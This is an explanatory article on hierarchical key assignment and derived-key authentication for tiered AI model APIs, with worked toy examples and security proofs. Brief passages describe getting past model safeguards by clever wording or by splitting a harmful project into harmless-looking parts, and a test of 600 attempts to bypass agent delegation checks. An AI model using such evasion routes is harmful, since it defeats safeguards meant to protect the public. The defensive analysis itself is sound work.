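The basic version is security against **key recovery**. The challenger sets up the hierarchy and publishes the scheme's public information. The attacker chooses classes to corrupt, one at a time, and receives the secret held in each. The attacker then names a target class that none of the corrupted classes may access, and guesses its key. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of guessing correctly. The definition covers collusion because the attacker can corrupt several classes and combine their secrets.

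Atallah and colleagues prove that their edge-value scheme meets this definition. Suppose the target is the blue key, and the attacker has corrupted only the standard tier. The proof changes the game in small steps:

1. It replaces F under the red key with a truly random function. If the attacker's success changed noticeably, the attacker could be used to distinguish F from a random function, contradicting the assumption that F is pseudorandom.
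2. The edge value from red to blue is now the blue key XORed with a random string, so it reveals nothing about the blue key.
3. The proof makes the same replacement under the blue key, which hides any information about it in the edge value from blue to standard.
4. Nothing the attacker can see now depends on the blue key, so the attacker can only guess.

For a target fixed in advance, the attacker's chance of success is at most 1/2^b + hε, where b is the key length in bits, h is the number of classes at or above the target, and ε is the best chance of telling F from a random function. If the attacker can choose the target during the game, the bound is multiplied by the number of classes. With three tiers and a sound choice of F, it is still tiny.

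Akl and Taylor's scheme had no full proof until much later, when D'Arco, De Santis and Masucci (2010) proved in *Variations on a Theme by Akl and Taylor* that versions of it are secure against key recovery. Castiglione and colleagues explain that the proof's assumption depends on how the provider picks the primes for the exponents. If it uses the smallest odd primes, roots of those degrees must be hard to extract, whereas if it picks large primes at random, roots of a random degree must be hard to extract. Some researchers have wondered whether roots of small degree might be easier to extract, and Castiglione and colleagues know of no analysis comparing the two assumptions. Random primes avoid that worry but make the exponents larger.

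A scheme can meet the definition of key-recovery resistance and still reveal half the bits of every key, provided the other half remains infeasible to guess. This is a problem if the key is later used to protect messages, because the usual security proofs for encryption and MACs apply only to keys that look completely random to the attacker.

The stricter version, **key indistinguishability**, rules out such leaks. The attacker corrupts classes as before and names a target, but then only has to tell the target's key from a random string of the same length. The challenger flips a coin to decide which of the two to show. A scheme is secure if no realistic attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

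All three constructions fail this test in the forms described so far, because an attacker can use a lower key to check whether a proposed higher key is real. In the toy chain, suppose an attacker holds the standard key, 76, and the challenger offers 241 as the blue key. The attacker computes 241^7 mod 253, gets 76 and concludes that the key is real. If the challenger had offered 100, the result would have been 12, and the attacker would have known the key was fake. In the HMAC tree, the attacker can run the proposed blue key through HMAC with the name "standard" and compare the result with the actual standard key.

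### Separating derivation from access

The test succeeds because one key does two jobs, granting access to its own class and leading to the keys below. *Practical Constructions for the Efficient Cryptographic Enforcement of Interval-Based Access Control Policies*, published in 2010, describes the remedy. *Practical Constructions* (2010) gives each class a separate secret, from which the holder can compute both the class's key and the secrets of lower classes. For the HMAC tree, that could look like this:

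`child secret = HMAC(parent secret, "derive: " + child name)`

`access key = HMAC(class secret, "access")`

The provider issues the class secret to the customer, who uses it only for these calculations and authenticates with the access key. No other key is derived from the access key, so an attacker who holds the standard secret has nothing to check a guessed blue access key against. The words "derive" and "access" keep the inputs distinct, so the same output can't serve both purposes. *Safecloud* similarly derives separate roots for encryption and access near the top of its hierarchy.

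The separation also prevents a more direct attack. Suppose a red customer authenticates each request with the tag HMAC(red key, request), and the provider also computes the blue key as HMAC(red key, "blue"). If the customer sends the one-word request "blue", its tag is the blue key, and anyone who sees the tag can use the blue tier. Real requests are normally longer than one word, but a tier's security should not depend on what customers type.

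Alderman and Crampton (2013), in *On the Use of Key Assignment Schemes in Authentication Protocols*, give another reason to separate access keys from long-term secrets. In their protocols, a user proves possession of a key by encrypting a fresh value, which may give an eavesdropper matching pairs of plain and encrypted text to analyse. They advise using only derived keys for this, so that the user's long-term key never encrypts anything. They also suggest that only the central authority should hold the top key, to limit what an attacker can get by compromising a user. With separate access keys, even customers in the highest tier can authenticate without using their long-term secret.

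A customer could then keep the class secret in protected hardware and load only the access key onto the machines that call the model. Someone who stole the red access key could still use the red tier, but couldn't compute the blue or standard access keys from that key.

Atallah and colleagues apply the same separation to their edge-value scheme. Each class has a secret S and a public label, from which its members compute two values:

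`derivation value t = F(S, 0 + label)`

`access key k = F(S, 1 + label)`

In these formulas, the plus sign means joining two strings. For each edge, the provider computes a temporary key, F(higher t, lower label), uses it to encrypt the lower class's t and k together, and publishes the result. A red customer computes the red t, then the temporary key for the edge to blue, and decrypts the published value to get the blue t and k. The customer can then use the blue t to get the standard tier's t and k in the same way. The customer never learns or needs the blue S.

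This version satisfies key indistinguishability for any hierarchy without cycles. The customer still stores one secret, but each step down now needs a decryption as well as an evaluation of F, and each edge value is longer because it contains two encrypted values. D'Arco and colleagues give a general method for converting any scheme that resists key recovery, including Akl and Taylor's, into one that satisfies key indistinguishability.

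Access keys are more exposed than class secrets because customers use them constantly. Freire, Paterson and Poettering's *Simple, Efficient and Strongly KI-Secure Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes* (2012) therefore introduces a stricter security definition, in which the attacker can also obtain the access keys of classes above the target, though not their secrets. A leaked red access key, for example, must not help the attacker recognise the blue one. *On the Equivalence of Two Security Notions for Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes* (2014) shows that this definition is equivalent to ordinary key indistinguishability for attackers with unlimited computing power, and Castiglione and colleagues cite a later proof for attackers with realistic computing power. A provider that meets the ordinary definition therefore already has this protection.

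### What the proofs assume

The security proof for the basic edge-value scheme requires F to be pseudorandom. The proof for the version with separate keys also requires an encryption method that remains secure when attackers can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. HMAC is a common choice for F, but its pseudorandomness depends on an assumption about the underlying hash function. The proof for Akl and Taylor's scheme relies on the assumption that extracting roots modulo n is infeasible.

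The proofs also depend on a central authority generating the keys correctly and delivering them in secret. Castiglione and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise this authority, but acknowledge that it is a single point of failure. For an AI service, the authority would presumably be the provider. If attackers stole the secret at the top of a derivation tree, they could derive every key below it, however strong the one-way function. They could also guess that secret if it were generated from predictable random numbers.

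The hierarchy is also fixed in the basic games. Castiglione and colleagues analyse a larger game in which the attacker can request changes, such as adding a class or replacing a key, and can corrupt classes between changes. A proof for a fixed hierarchy does not automatically cover this game, because an old key might help the attacker compute a new one.

Neither security definition rules out key sharing. A red customer who gives the red key to a blue customer has not broken the scheme, because the definitions only rule out computing a key that nobody in the group was entitled to hold.

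## What would an API tier check built from derived keys guarantee?

This illustrative design combines parts from published cryptography, but public documents show no AI provider combining them this way. It uses the three hypothetical tiers from before, with red above blue and blue above standard. The caller authenticates each request with a MAC tag instead of sending an API key.

### Building the keys

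The provider generates one random secret, the root, and never gives it to anyone. From the root it can compute a secret for each customer, and from that a chain of tier secrets. For customer 42, the calculations are:

`customer secret = HMAC(root, "customer: 42")`

`red secret = HMAC(customer secret, "derive: red")`

`blue secret = HMAC(red secret, "derive: blue")`

`standard secret = HMAC(blue secret, "derive: standard")`

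Each tier also has an access key, which the customer uses to tag requests:

`blue access key = HMAC(blue secret, "access")`

Suppose customer 42 is a malware-analysis company approved for the blue tier. The provider sends it the blue secret once, over a secure connection. The company can then compute the standard secret and the blue and standard access keys, but not the red secret. If it later gains red approval, the provider sends it the red secret. Its existing blue and standard keys keep working because they can also be derived from the red secret.

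Of these keys, the provider needs to store only the root. A server that holds the root can take the number 42 and the word "blue" from a request and compute the blue access key with four HMACs. Cacic's *Indirect key derivation schemes for key management of access hierarchies* uses a similar idea for large tree-shaped hierarchies. It gives each class an address from which a program can work out the path of derivations leading to its key.

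### One key per tier or one per customer

A simpler design would leave out the customer secret and give every blue customer the same blue key. Most key assignment schemes produce shared keys of this kind, called class keys. They suit encrypted files, where every entitled reader opens the same copy. API customers send separate requests, so two blue customers never need the same key.

If all blue-tier customers shared one key, a valid tag would show only that one of them sent the request. The request could include a customer number, but any blue-tier customer could enter another's number and compute a valid tag for the request, so the provider could not safely use the number for billing or for tracing misuse. If one of 300 customers leaked the key, the provider would have to replace it for all 300.

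Customer keys avoid both problems but require one extra HMAC per request. If customer 42's blue key leaks, only customer 42 needs a new one. The rest of this design therefore uses customer keys.

This scheme derives keys by customer first and then by tier, so customers can compute their own keys for lower tiers. But it also means that even a server handling only standard requests needs either the root key or a stored key for every customer.

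Facebook has derived keys in the opposite order, service first and then user. *API Tokens* (2021), a survey by the hosting company Fly.io, describes how Facebook's central authentication service computes a key for each internal service, such as HMAC(root, "Messages"). It then computes Alice's key for that service as HMAC(Messages key, "Alice"). The Messages servers can compute any user's key for their own service without holding the root key.

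An AI provider could copy this by giving its standard-tier servers a single standard-tier secret and deriving every customer's standard key from it. Someone who broke into those servers would get no blue or red keys. But customer 42 could no longer compute its standard key from its blue one, since the two would come from different secrets. Published edge values like those of Atallah and colleagues could make that possible again, but the provider would have to store one for each customer and each step down in tier.

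### A request that succeeds

The malware-analysis company wants a model to explain what a suspicious file does. The request and the check go as follows:

1. The company's software writes a request containing the customer number 42, the tier name "blue", the model's name, the current time, a fresh random number and the prompt.
2. It computes HMAC(blue access key, request) and sends the result with the request as a tag.
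3. The provider's server checks that the time is within, say, five minutes of its own clock, and that it has not already accepted a request from this customer with the same random number.
4. The server computes customer 42's blue access key from the root, uses it to compute the tag for the request it received, and compares the two tags.
5. The tags match, so the server runs the model with the blue tier's safeguards.

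The time and the random number together prevent replay attacks. The server only has to store each random number until it would reject the request as too old, which keeps the list of stored numbers short.

The customer and the server must also write the request in exactly the same form, since one extra space would change the tag. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, uses a similar check, and its rules specify the order of the headers, the use of capitals and the encoding of unusual characters. AWS warns that programming languages' built-in encoding functions may not follow these rules. *API Tokens* notes that putting requests into a standard form was a source of vulnerabilities in early implementations of the AWS scheme.

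### An attempt to climb

Now suppose a dishonest employee at the same company wants to use the red tier. The employee has the blue secret and could try several things:

- **Writing "red" in the request and tagging it with the blue access key.** The server computes the tag with the red access key, because the request names that tier, and the tags don't match.
- **Recording a valid blue request and changing the tier name.** This fails for the same reason.
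- **Working back from the blue secret to the red one.** This would mean inverting HMAC.
- **Pooling keys with other customers.** Those keys come from different customer secrets, so they reveal nothing useful about customer 42's red secret.
- **Guessing the tag.** A 256-bit tag gives each guess one chance in 2^256.

In every case the server refuses the request and the model never runs. OpenAI's API would also refuse it, but because of the entitlement record rather than a missing key.

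### The exact guarantee

The guarantee assumes that HMAC is pseudorandom, the root stays secret and the server performs the check correctly. Under these assumptions, a caller without customer 42's red secret, red access key or anything from which to compute either has only a negligible chance of producing a new request that the server accepts as a red request from customer 42. This holds even if the caller has customer 42's blue secret, has recorded earlier red requests, and colludes with any number of other customers.

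The guarantee covers only new requests because a recorded red request already has a valid tag, and only the time and the random number stop someone from sending it again. The guarantee also applies to each customer separately. If customer 43 has red approval and joins the group, the group can send red requests as customer 43, but not as customer 42.

The access keys are separate from the secrets used for derivation, so the red access key looks random to this caller. When HMAC's key is random, nobody without the key can predict the tag of a message they have not seen tagged. A caller who could forge red requests could therefore tell HMAC from a random function.

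The proof does not cover the software around the check. If a programming error made the server skip the comparison for some requests, those requests would succeed with any tag.

### What a valid tag does not establish

A valid red tag shows that whoever made it had the red key, but not that the provider was right to issue that key. A firm that got through the application with forged client references would have a key that works as well as anyone's.

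The check also does not show who is using the key, because an approved tester, a friend of the tester and a thief would all compute the same tag. An eavesdropper cannot copy the key from a request, but someone who breaks into the machine that stores it can still take it.

The key also keeps working after the provider decides the customer should no longer have access, unless the server makes another check, such as against a list of withdrawn keys.

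A red customer can misuse the tier while following every technical rule, for example by asking for an exploit against somebody else's server. A blue customer may be able to do some red work without a red key. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, warns that people can split a harmful project into parts that look harmless. An API server that checks each request's tag would accept every part as a valid blue request.

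The check also wouldn't guarantee how the model itself behaves. Anthropic's strongest models are an example. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so anyone may use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, it described how these safeguards worked. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes the query was harmless. Mythos 5 was the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

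If Anthropic used derived keys for these two products, the server would use the key to choose which safeguards to apply, but separating the two tiers would still depend on those safeguards. A Fable user with a valid low-tier tag who worded a request cleverly enough to evade them would get an answer from the same model that Mythos customers use, without breaking any cryptography.

The separation is firmer where a higher tier gives access to a different model, as OpenAI's Red tier does with GPT-5.6 Cyber. A cleverly worded prompt cannot make the server run a model outside the caller's tier, though it may still get harmful output from the models the caller can use.

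### Why not look the tier up?

The provider could refuse the dishonest employee without deriving any keys. It could give each customer one random key, record the customer's approved tier beside it and refuse red requests from customers whose recorded tier is blue. AI companies do roughly this now, and it gives the same protection against climbing to a higher tier as derived keys would.

*API Tokens* recommends, in general, keeping a table of random tokens, linking them to users and linking the users to what they may do. It describes this approach as very hard to beat for security and good enough for most applications. The tokens are easy to revoke, and the permissions are ordinary program code. With a lookup, an AI provider can also move a customer up or down a tier just by changing the record.

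A lookup can also limit the damage if someone breaks into the provider. A server can recognise a long random API key by storing only its hash, so a thief who copies the stored hashes gets no working keys. A server that checks derived keys needs to use the root for every request, and anyone who steals the root can compute every customer's red key. Protected hardware could make the root harder to steal, but an intruder who controlled the server might still be able to use the hardware to generate valid keys.

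Derived keys therefore need some other advantage. Supporters could argue that customers can create weaker credentials without contacting the provider, that servers can check a tier without a database, and that a leaked low-tier key does less damage. Existing systems provide some evidence on all three claims.

### Creating weaker credentials offline

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with red approval runs an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task. The agent hands routine patch checking to a second agent. The firm doesn't want the second agent to have red access, so its software computes the blue secret and passes on only that. The provider doesn't have to create a new credential or know about it.

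Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, proposed a more flexible way to do this. A macaroon is a credential that contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a tag. The service that issues it computes the first tag from the identifier with a secret root key. Anyone who holds the macaroon can then add a caveat, using the current tag as the key:

`new tag = HMAC(old tag, caveat)`

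The holder passes on the macaroon with the new tag but not the old one. The recipient could delete the caveat from the list, but would then need the old tag, which can't be computed from the new one without inverting HMAC. When the recipient makes a request, the service recomputes the whole chain from its root key, compares the last tag with the one it received, and checks that every caveat is true. López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, formally defined security for macaroons and analysed several constructions.

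With macaroons, the firm could add the caveats "tier no higher than blue", "expires at 17:00" and "only from this network address" before passing the credential on. The key chain in the illustration can limit only the tier, and the blue secret would work until the provider replaced or blocked it. Macaroons are therefore better for delegation, although they use the same chained HMACs.

Macaroons share a limitation with the tier keys. Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the root key, which can also create new macaroons. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that any verifier could therefore forge them. AIP, a protocol for AI agents, instead uses signatures that are created with a private key and checked with a public one, so a server can check tokens without being able to make them. Each agent that passes on work adds a signed block, which may narrow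 the permitted tools, spending limit or expiry time but not widen them.

Birgisson and colleagues preferred HMAC partly because it was fast. They measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC of a short message and 458 for an RSA signature. That difference matters less now. Prakash's faster implementation checks the signature and contents of a simple AIP token in 49 microseconds.

Prakash also made 600 attempts to get past AIP's checks, 100 in each of six categories, and AIP rejected them all. A plain signed token with no chain of blocks rejected every attempt in four of the categories, including using a tool outside the agent's permissions. It failed to stop agents from delegating more times than allowed or without giving a reason. So the plain token did as well as the chain at stopping a caller from reaching a higher tier. Prakash chose attacks that AIP's rules address directly, and acknowledges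 that AIP doesn't stop someone from misusing permitted tools or replaying a stolen token before it expires.

It is less clear how many customers would use offline delegation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes offline delegation as suited to decentralised networks of agents. For systems with a central hub, the paper describes an online method in which an agent requests a weaker token from a central server. A model API is a hub because every request already goes to the provider. Getting a weaker token would therefore take only one more call.

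Fly.io adopted macaroons after its survey and reported the results in *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025). By then it considered itself the internet's largest user of them. Its customers could restrict their own tokens, but few did. The company's own software restricted tokens constantly, for example by locking a token to one machine so that a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. If AI customers behave similarly, the ability to restrict tokens will mainly help those who run many automated agents.

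A provider might not want customers to be able to create keys offline. Anthropic allows only members of the team named in the application to use its two higher tiers. If a red customer can create blue keys offline, the provider has no record of who receives them.

### Checking a tier without a database

The server in the illustration can verify without a lookup that the provider once approved customer 42 for the blue tier, because only the provider could have supplied the blue secret. Systems already in use still look things up. For example, a request to AWS includes the ID of the customer's access key. AWS uses that ID to find the matching secret, then repeats the customer's calculation to check the tag.

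In Birgisson and colleagues' design, a service can store each macaroon's root key in a database and revoke the macaroon by deleting the entry. Or it can encrypt the root key and put it in the macaroon itself, which avoids the database but requires another mechanism for revocation.

To check a macaroon, Fly.io looks up the random value at its start in a database and checks a list of revoked macaroons. The database is only a few dozen megabytes because Fly.io stores just one root key per customer organisation, and most of the data is the revocation list.

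Chaining does reduce how often Fly.io's servers consult this database. Once a server has had a macaroon checked, it can check any narrower macaroon made from it on its own, so the servers handle more than 98% of checks from their own memory. They regularly check the database for new revocations, and if they lose contact for too long, they clear that memory.

Recent designs for AI agents also combine signed credentials with stored information. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a server can check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, but before an agent acts, a gateway checks whether the token has been revoked and how much of its budget remains. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that restricting a token's permissions offline cannot determine who owns a budget. If two agents each have a copy of a token worth $5, both could spend $5 unless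 the system tracks their combined spending.

AI tiers depend on this kind of changing information. Anthropic suspends a tier when an organisation exceeds its user limit, and OpenAI lets an owner switch Red off for a project. A key issued before either change cannot reflect it, so the server would have to check a record anyway.

Skipping the lookup wouldn't make a noticeable difference to speed either. At 2.8 microseconds per HMAC, deriving the blue access key and computing the tag for a short request would take about 14 microseconds. Prakash timed a task in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, or less than 0.1%. A database query that took a few milliseconds would be just as hard to notice.

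A stronger reason is reliability. Fly.io has servers around the world and dislikes depending on connections across oceans, which often fail. An AI provider with distant data centres could use derived keys to keep checking tiers when a connection fails, but recent changes to the records would not take effect until the connection returned.

### Containing a leaked key

The best-known chain of derived keys at an API is Signature Version 4, which AWS customers use to authenticate their requests. The customer starts with a long-term secret key and computes:

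`date key = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)`

`region key = HMAC(date key, region)`

`service key = HMAC(region key, service)`

`signing key = HMAC(service key, "aws4_request")`

The region is the group of data centres that will handle the request. The customer uses the signing key to compute a tag over a summary of the request that includes the time. Someone who steals only the signing key for 5 December cannot compute the key for 6 December, or for another region or service. The long-term secret can stay on a better-protected machine.

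The tier design could also use the date step. If the firm mixed the date into the blue access key before giving it to a contractor, the contractor's key would stop working at the end of the day. The server would compute only one more HMAC to check it.

The date, region and service in AWS's derivation chain limit where and when a key works, but none of them is an access tier. AWS uses separate access policies to decide what the customer may do. A variant called Signature Version 4a removes the region from the key derivation, and the customer instead lists the permitted regions in a signed header. A tier name could likewise be a signed field that the server compares with the customer's record, with no separate key for each tier.

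Dynaseal does something close to this for AI models. Zhao, Nan and colleagues (2025) consider a phone app that uses a company's language model. If the developer puts an API key in the app, users can extract it. If the app sends everything through the developer's own server, that server has to carry all the traffic.

With Dynaseal, the developer's server gives the user's phone a signed token naming one model and a maximum amount of text. The phone sends the token directly to the AI provider, which checks the signature and enforces both limits. If the user edits the token to name a more powerful model, the signature no longer matches. The token can expire after as little as one second, so a thief has almost no time to use it.

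Dynaseal shows how a credential can restrict which model a caller reaches, but the developer's server signs every token with the same secret instead of using a key hierarchy. Zhao and colleagues compare its features and network traffic with those of other methods, but report no attempts to attack it. An AI provider could add a tier to the signed limits, but would still need its own record of which tiers the developer may offer.

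Both AWS and Dynaseal limit the damage from a leak by putting a weaker credential on the more exposed machine. The provider could get the same protection by issuing separate random keys for red and blue, since a thief who stole the blue key would learn nothing about the red one. Deriving the blue key saves the provider from delivering and storing it, but with three tiers this saves at most two keys per customer.

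Using both checks offers a benefit that neither has alone. If a faulty update to the provider's database marked every customer as approved for red, a server that checked only the record would open the red tier to all of them. If the server also required a tag made with the red access key, it would still refuse every customer who had never received a red secret.

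## What if the tiers do not form a tree, or change?

The red, blue and standard tiers form a chain, which a derivation tree handles easily. With biology added, the tiers no longer form a chain. Suppose a provider has a general tier, a cyber tier, a biology tier and a top tier for organisations it has approved for both specialities. The cyber and biology tiers both include general access, but neither includes the other, so the four tiers form a diamond with the top tier above cyber and biology and the general tier below them.

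### Two routes to general access

Each secret in a derivation tree is computed from a single parent. The general secret could be HMAC(cyber secret, "general") or HMAC(biology secret, "general"), but these are different strings, and a cyber customer can compute only the first.

The provider could derive the general secret from the cyber one and give every biology customer a second key for general access. Crampton, Farley and colleagues accept such extra keys when they divide a hierarchy into trees. Or the provider could keep both strings and let its server accept either, with customers indicating in each request which route they took. That works at an API, where the server only has to verify the general key. It would not work for an encrypted file, because each copy is encrypted with only one key.

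Akl and Taylor's scheme needs neither workaround. The primes can be the same as in the earlier collusion example, with 3 for the top tier, 7 for cyber and 13 for biology. The general tier's own prime never comes up, since every tier includes general access. With the toy values n = 253 and K0 = 10, the exponents and keys are:

| Tier | May not access | Exponent | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Nothing | 1 | 10 |
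| Cyber | Top, biology | 3 × 13 = 39 | 10^39 mod 253 = 109 |
| Biology | Top, cyber | 3 × 7 = 21 | 10^21 mod 253 = 76 |
| General | Top, cyber, biology | 3 × 7 × 13 = 273 | 10^273 mod 253 = 43 |

A cyber customer divides 273 by 39 to get 7, then computes 109^7 mod 253, which is 43. A biology customer divides 273 by 21 to get 13, then computes 76^13 mod 253, which is also 43.

Neither customer can derive the other's key. A cyber customer can compute only powers of K0 whose exponents are multiples of 39, and biology's exponent, 21, is not one of them. The general key doesn't help, because its exponent, 273, is also a multiple of 39. Likewise, a biology customer can compute only powers whose exponents are multiples of 21, and 39 is not one. As before, this holds only if n is too large to factor.

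The two customers can't get the top key by pooling their keys either. Together they can already use both branches, but they can't use whatever else the top tier permits, such as a model that combines the two specialities.

The edge-value scheme also handles the diamond, which Blanton uses as a worked example. The provider picks four random keys and publishes one value for each of the four links. Suppose the general key is 0101, F(cyber key, general label) is 1110 and F(biology key, general label) is 0011. The provider publishes 1011 for the link from cyber and 0110 for the link from biology. A cyber customer XORs 1110 with 1011, a biology customer XORs 0011 with 0110, and both get 0101. The cyber customer can't derive the biology key from the general key without inverting F.

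### Permissions that do not rank

The diamond is a realistic shape. Anthropic verifies life scientists separately from its cyber customers, so approval for one kind of work does not imply approval for the other.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme looks more like a chain, but it branches near the top. The extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber would by itself only add a tier above Red. But OpenAI says an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is open only to organisations that already had access to it. One Red customer may therefore have only the older model and another only the newer one, so neither ranks above the other. A third may have both, which completes another diamond.

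GPT-6 Cyber also has conditions that are not levels of trust, such as the registered network address. OpenAI requires the Private Safety Processing feature for projects that use Zero Data Retention, an arrangement that limits what OpenAI keeps. A customer's key cannot show where a request came from or how a project is configured, so the server has to check both.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a customer's own examples, is even harder to place among the tiers. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, the reference page for the Red cyber models, listed fine-tuning as "not supported" in September 2026. Approved customers could ask those models for exploits but could not fine-tune them.

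A provider has good reasons to keep the two permissions separate. A query tier controls which answers a caller may get, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself and can weaken its refusals. A provider might trust a penetration-testing firm to request exploits under monitoring without trusting it to alter the model. It might also let an insurer that has no need for exploits fine-tune a small model to sort claims forms.

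The provider has to treat fine-tuning as a separate class, incomparable with the higher query tiers. If fine-tuning ranked above Red in the chain, the insurer could derive the Red key from its own key and use the exploit tools. If it ranked below Red, every Red customer could fine-tune.

### How quickly the classes multiply

Each new independent permission doubles the number of combinations, so three query tiers, each with or without fine-tuning, make six classes. If a customer can meet or fail each of n independent conditions, there are 2^n combinations, and a key assignment scheme may need a class for each. Four conditions may require 16 classes, and ten may require 1,024.

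Dependencies between conditions reduce the number of classes. Approval for Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber would be three conditions, but Red requires Blue and GPT-6 Cyber requires Red, so they make four classes instead of eight. The provider can also leave out combinations that no customer has.

A computer could still store the full hierarchy for ten conditions, which has 5,120 links. The edge-value scheme would publish about 200 kilobytes of labels and edge values at 256 bits each. In Akl and Taylor's scheme, the longest exponents would run to roughly 3,500 decimal digits. Storage would be less of a problem than the work of the provider's staff, who have to define and check the classes, because an eleventh condition could double the number of classes.

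It is simpler to issue one key per condition and require a tag from each key that a request needs. A customer then needs at most ten keys for ten conditions. This would be unsafe with class keys, because a cyber customer and a biology customer could each contribute a valid tag and together pass as one customer with both approvals.

Customer keys prevent that. If the provider computes a fine-tuning key as HMAC(customer secret, "fine-tuning"), the server can require the fine-tuning tag and the cyber tag to come from the same customer. The customer then holds several keys, which Akl and Taylor set out to avoid, but a company's software can easily manage a handful.

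### Attribute-based encryption

For encrypted files, attribute-based encryption is another way to deal with the multiplying classes. The authority issues each user a key for a set of attributes, such as "cyber" and "fine-tuning". In ciphertext-policy encryption, the version that suits tiers best, whoever encrypts a file attaches a rule, such as "cyber AND (fine-tuning OR staff)". A user can decrypt the file only if their attributes satisfy the rule, so the authority doesn't have to define a class for each combination.

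The encryption software enforces a rule by splitting a secret number. Suppose the number that unlocks the file is 17 and the rule is "cyber AND biology". The software splits 17 into two random parts, say 5 and 12, and locks one part to each attribute. A user needs both parts to recover the total. For an OR, the software locks the same number to each attribute, so either is enough. It handles longer rules by repeating these two steps. In a real system the numbers are very large and stay hidden in exponents, so users can combine the parts without seeing them.

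Two users could still try to combine one piece from each of their keys. To stop them, the authority picks a new random number for each user and mixes it into every piece of that user's key. The number cancels out at the end of decryption only if every piece contains the same one. A cyber user's piece and a biology user's piece contain different numbers, so decryption fails when they are combined.

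Castiglione and colleagues cite a design that combines this method with a hierarchy of identities as one of the first for hierarchical access to cloud storage. The usual constructions are slower than key derivation because they rely on pairings, operations on elliptic curves that take far longer than an HMAC. A user's key also grows with the number of attributes.

An API provider's server can check a rule such as "cyber AND fine-tuning" against the customer's entitlement record with one line of code. The provider could instead use attribute-based encryption, encrypting a random number under the rule for the requested job and running the job only if the customer sends the number back. However, the entitlement record will be up to date, while an attribute key issued in March will still contain March's attributes in June.

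### What each OpenAI tier unlocks

A tier's meaning can change even if its name and its members stay the same. In November 2026, OpenAI listed the effect of each Daybreak tier on each model:

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
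| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

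The Sol models are the clearest example of a tier changing. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. A malware analyst with Blue approval who upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol therefore returns to the standard safeguards, even though the analyst's approval has not changed.

OpenAI is also working on reduced refusals for Blue customers who use Astra, and it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027. The model behind a name can change too. In September, the alias `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` pointed to GPT-5.6 Cyber, but OpenAI can point such an alias at a newer model without customers changing their requests.

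A chain of tier keys would still work through all of this, because in every row Red permits at least as much as Blue, and Blue at least as much as standard. OpenAI could release a model and decide what each tier gets without changing any keys. But a Blue key would then prove only that the caller is a Blue customer, and the server would have to look up what Blue permits on GPT-6.1 Sol in a table like this one.

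The provider could encode the details in the keys by creating a class for each permission, such as "reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol". Every release would then add classes, and extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue would change the links between classes.

Even these narrower classes would fail for GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's newer models, because permission depends on the route a request takes as well as on the customer and the model. Red customers can get reduced refusals through the Responses API but not through the older Chat Completions interface. They can also get them in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work by turning on a Daybreak control.

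### Adding, splitting and reordering tiers

Providers also change the tiers themselves. Anthropic went from one level of cyber access to three in October 2026. How much work such a change would take in a key hierarchy depends on the scheme and where the new tiers go.

In a derivation tree, the provider can easily add a tier at the bottom by computing the new secret from its parent. Customers above the new tier can derive the secret too, once they know the tier's name. Adding a tier at the top is much harder, because the provider would need a new secret from which HMAC produces the existing top secret, and finding one means inverting HMAC. The provider instead has to create a new top secret and replace every secret below it. To avoid this, it could leave a few unused levels at the top from the start.

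In Akl and Taylor's scheme, the provider can add a tier above the top one because it knows the two secret primes and can extract roots. In the toy example, the top tier's key is 10, and the provider assigns the prime 17 to the new tier above it. The provider computes 10^13 mod 253, which is 153, and gives this key to the new tier's members. They can recover the old top key because 153^17 mod 253 is 10, and nobody else needs a new key.

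Adding a link between existing tiers takes more work. Suppose a provider has a top tier, a biology tier and a cyber tier, with a code-scanning tier below cyber only. Biologists write software too, so the provider decides to let biology customers use code scanning. Biology's old exponent includes code scanning's prime. The provider must remove that prime, and biology customers cannot compute the resulting lower power themselves.

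Castiglione and colleagues give a procedure for such changes. It assigns a new prime to each class that needs a new key, and takes a root of K0 as the new starting number. The degree of the root is the product of the new primes. For every class that keeps its key, the procedure multiplies the exponent by that same product, which cancels the root. If the original primes are 3 for top, 5 for biology, 7 for cyber and 11 for code scanning, and the new ones are 13 for top and 17 for biology, the result is:

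| Tier | Old exponent | New exponent | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 15 | Replaced |
| Biology | 231 | 1,365 | Replaced |
| Cyber | 15 | 3,315 | Unchanged |
| Code scanning | 105 | 23,205 | Unchanged |

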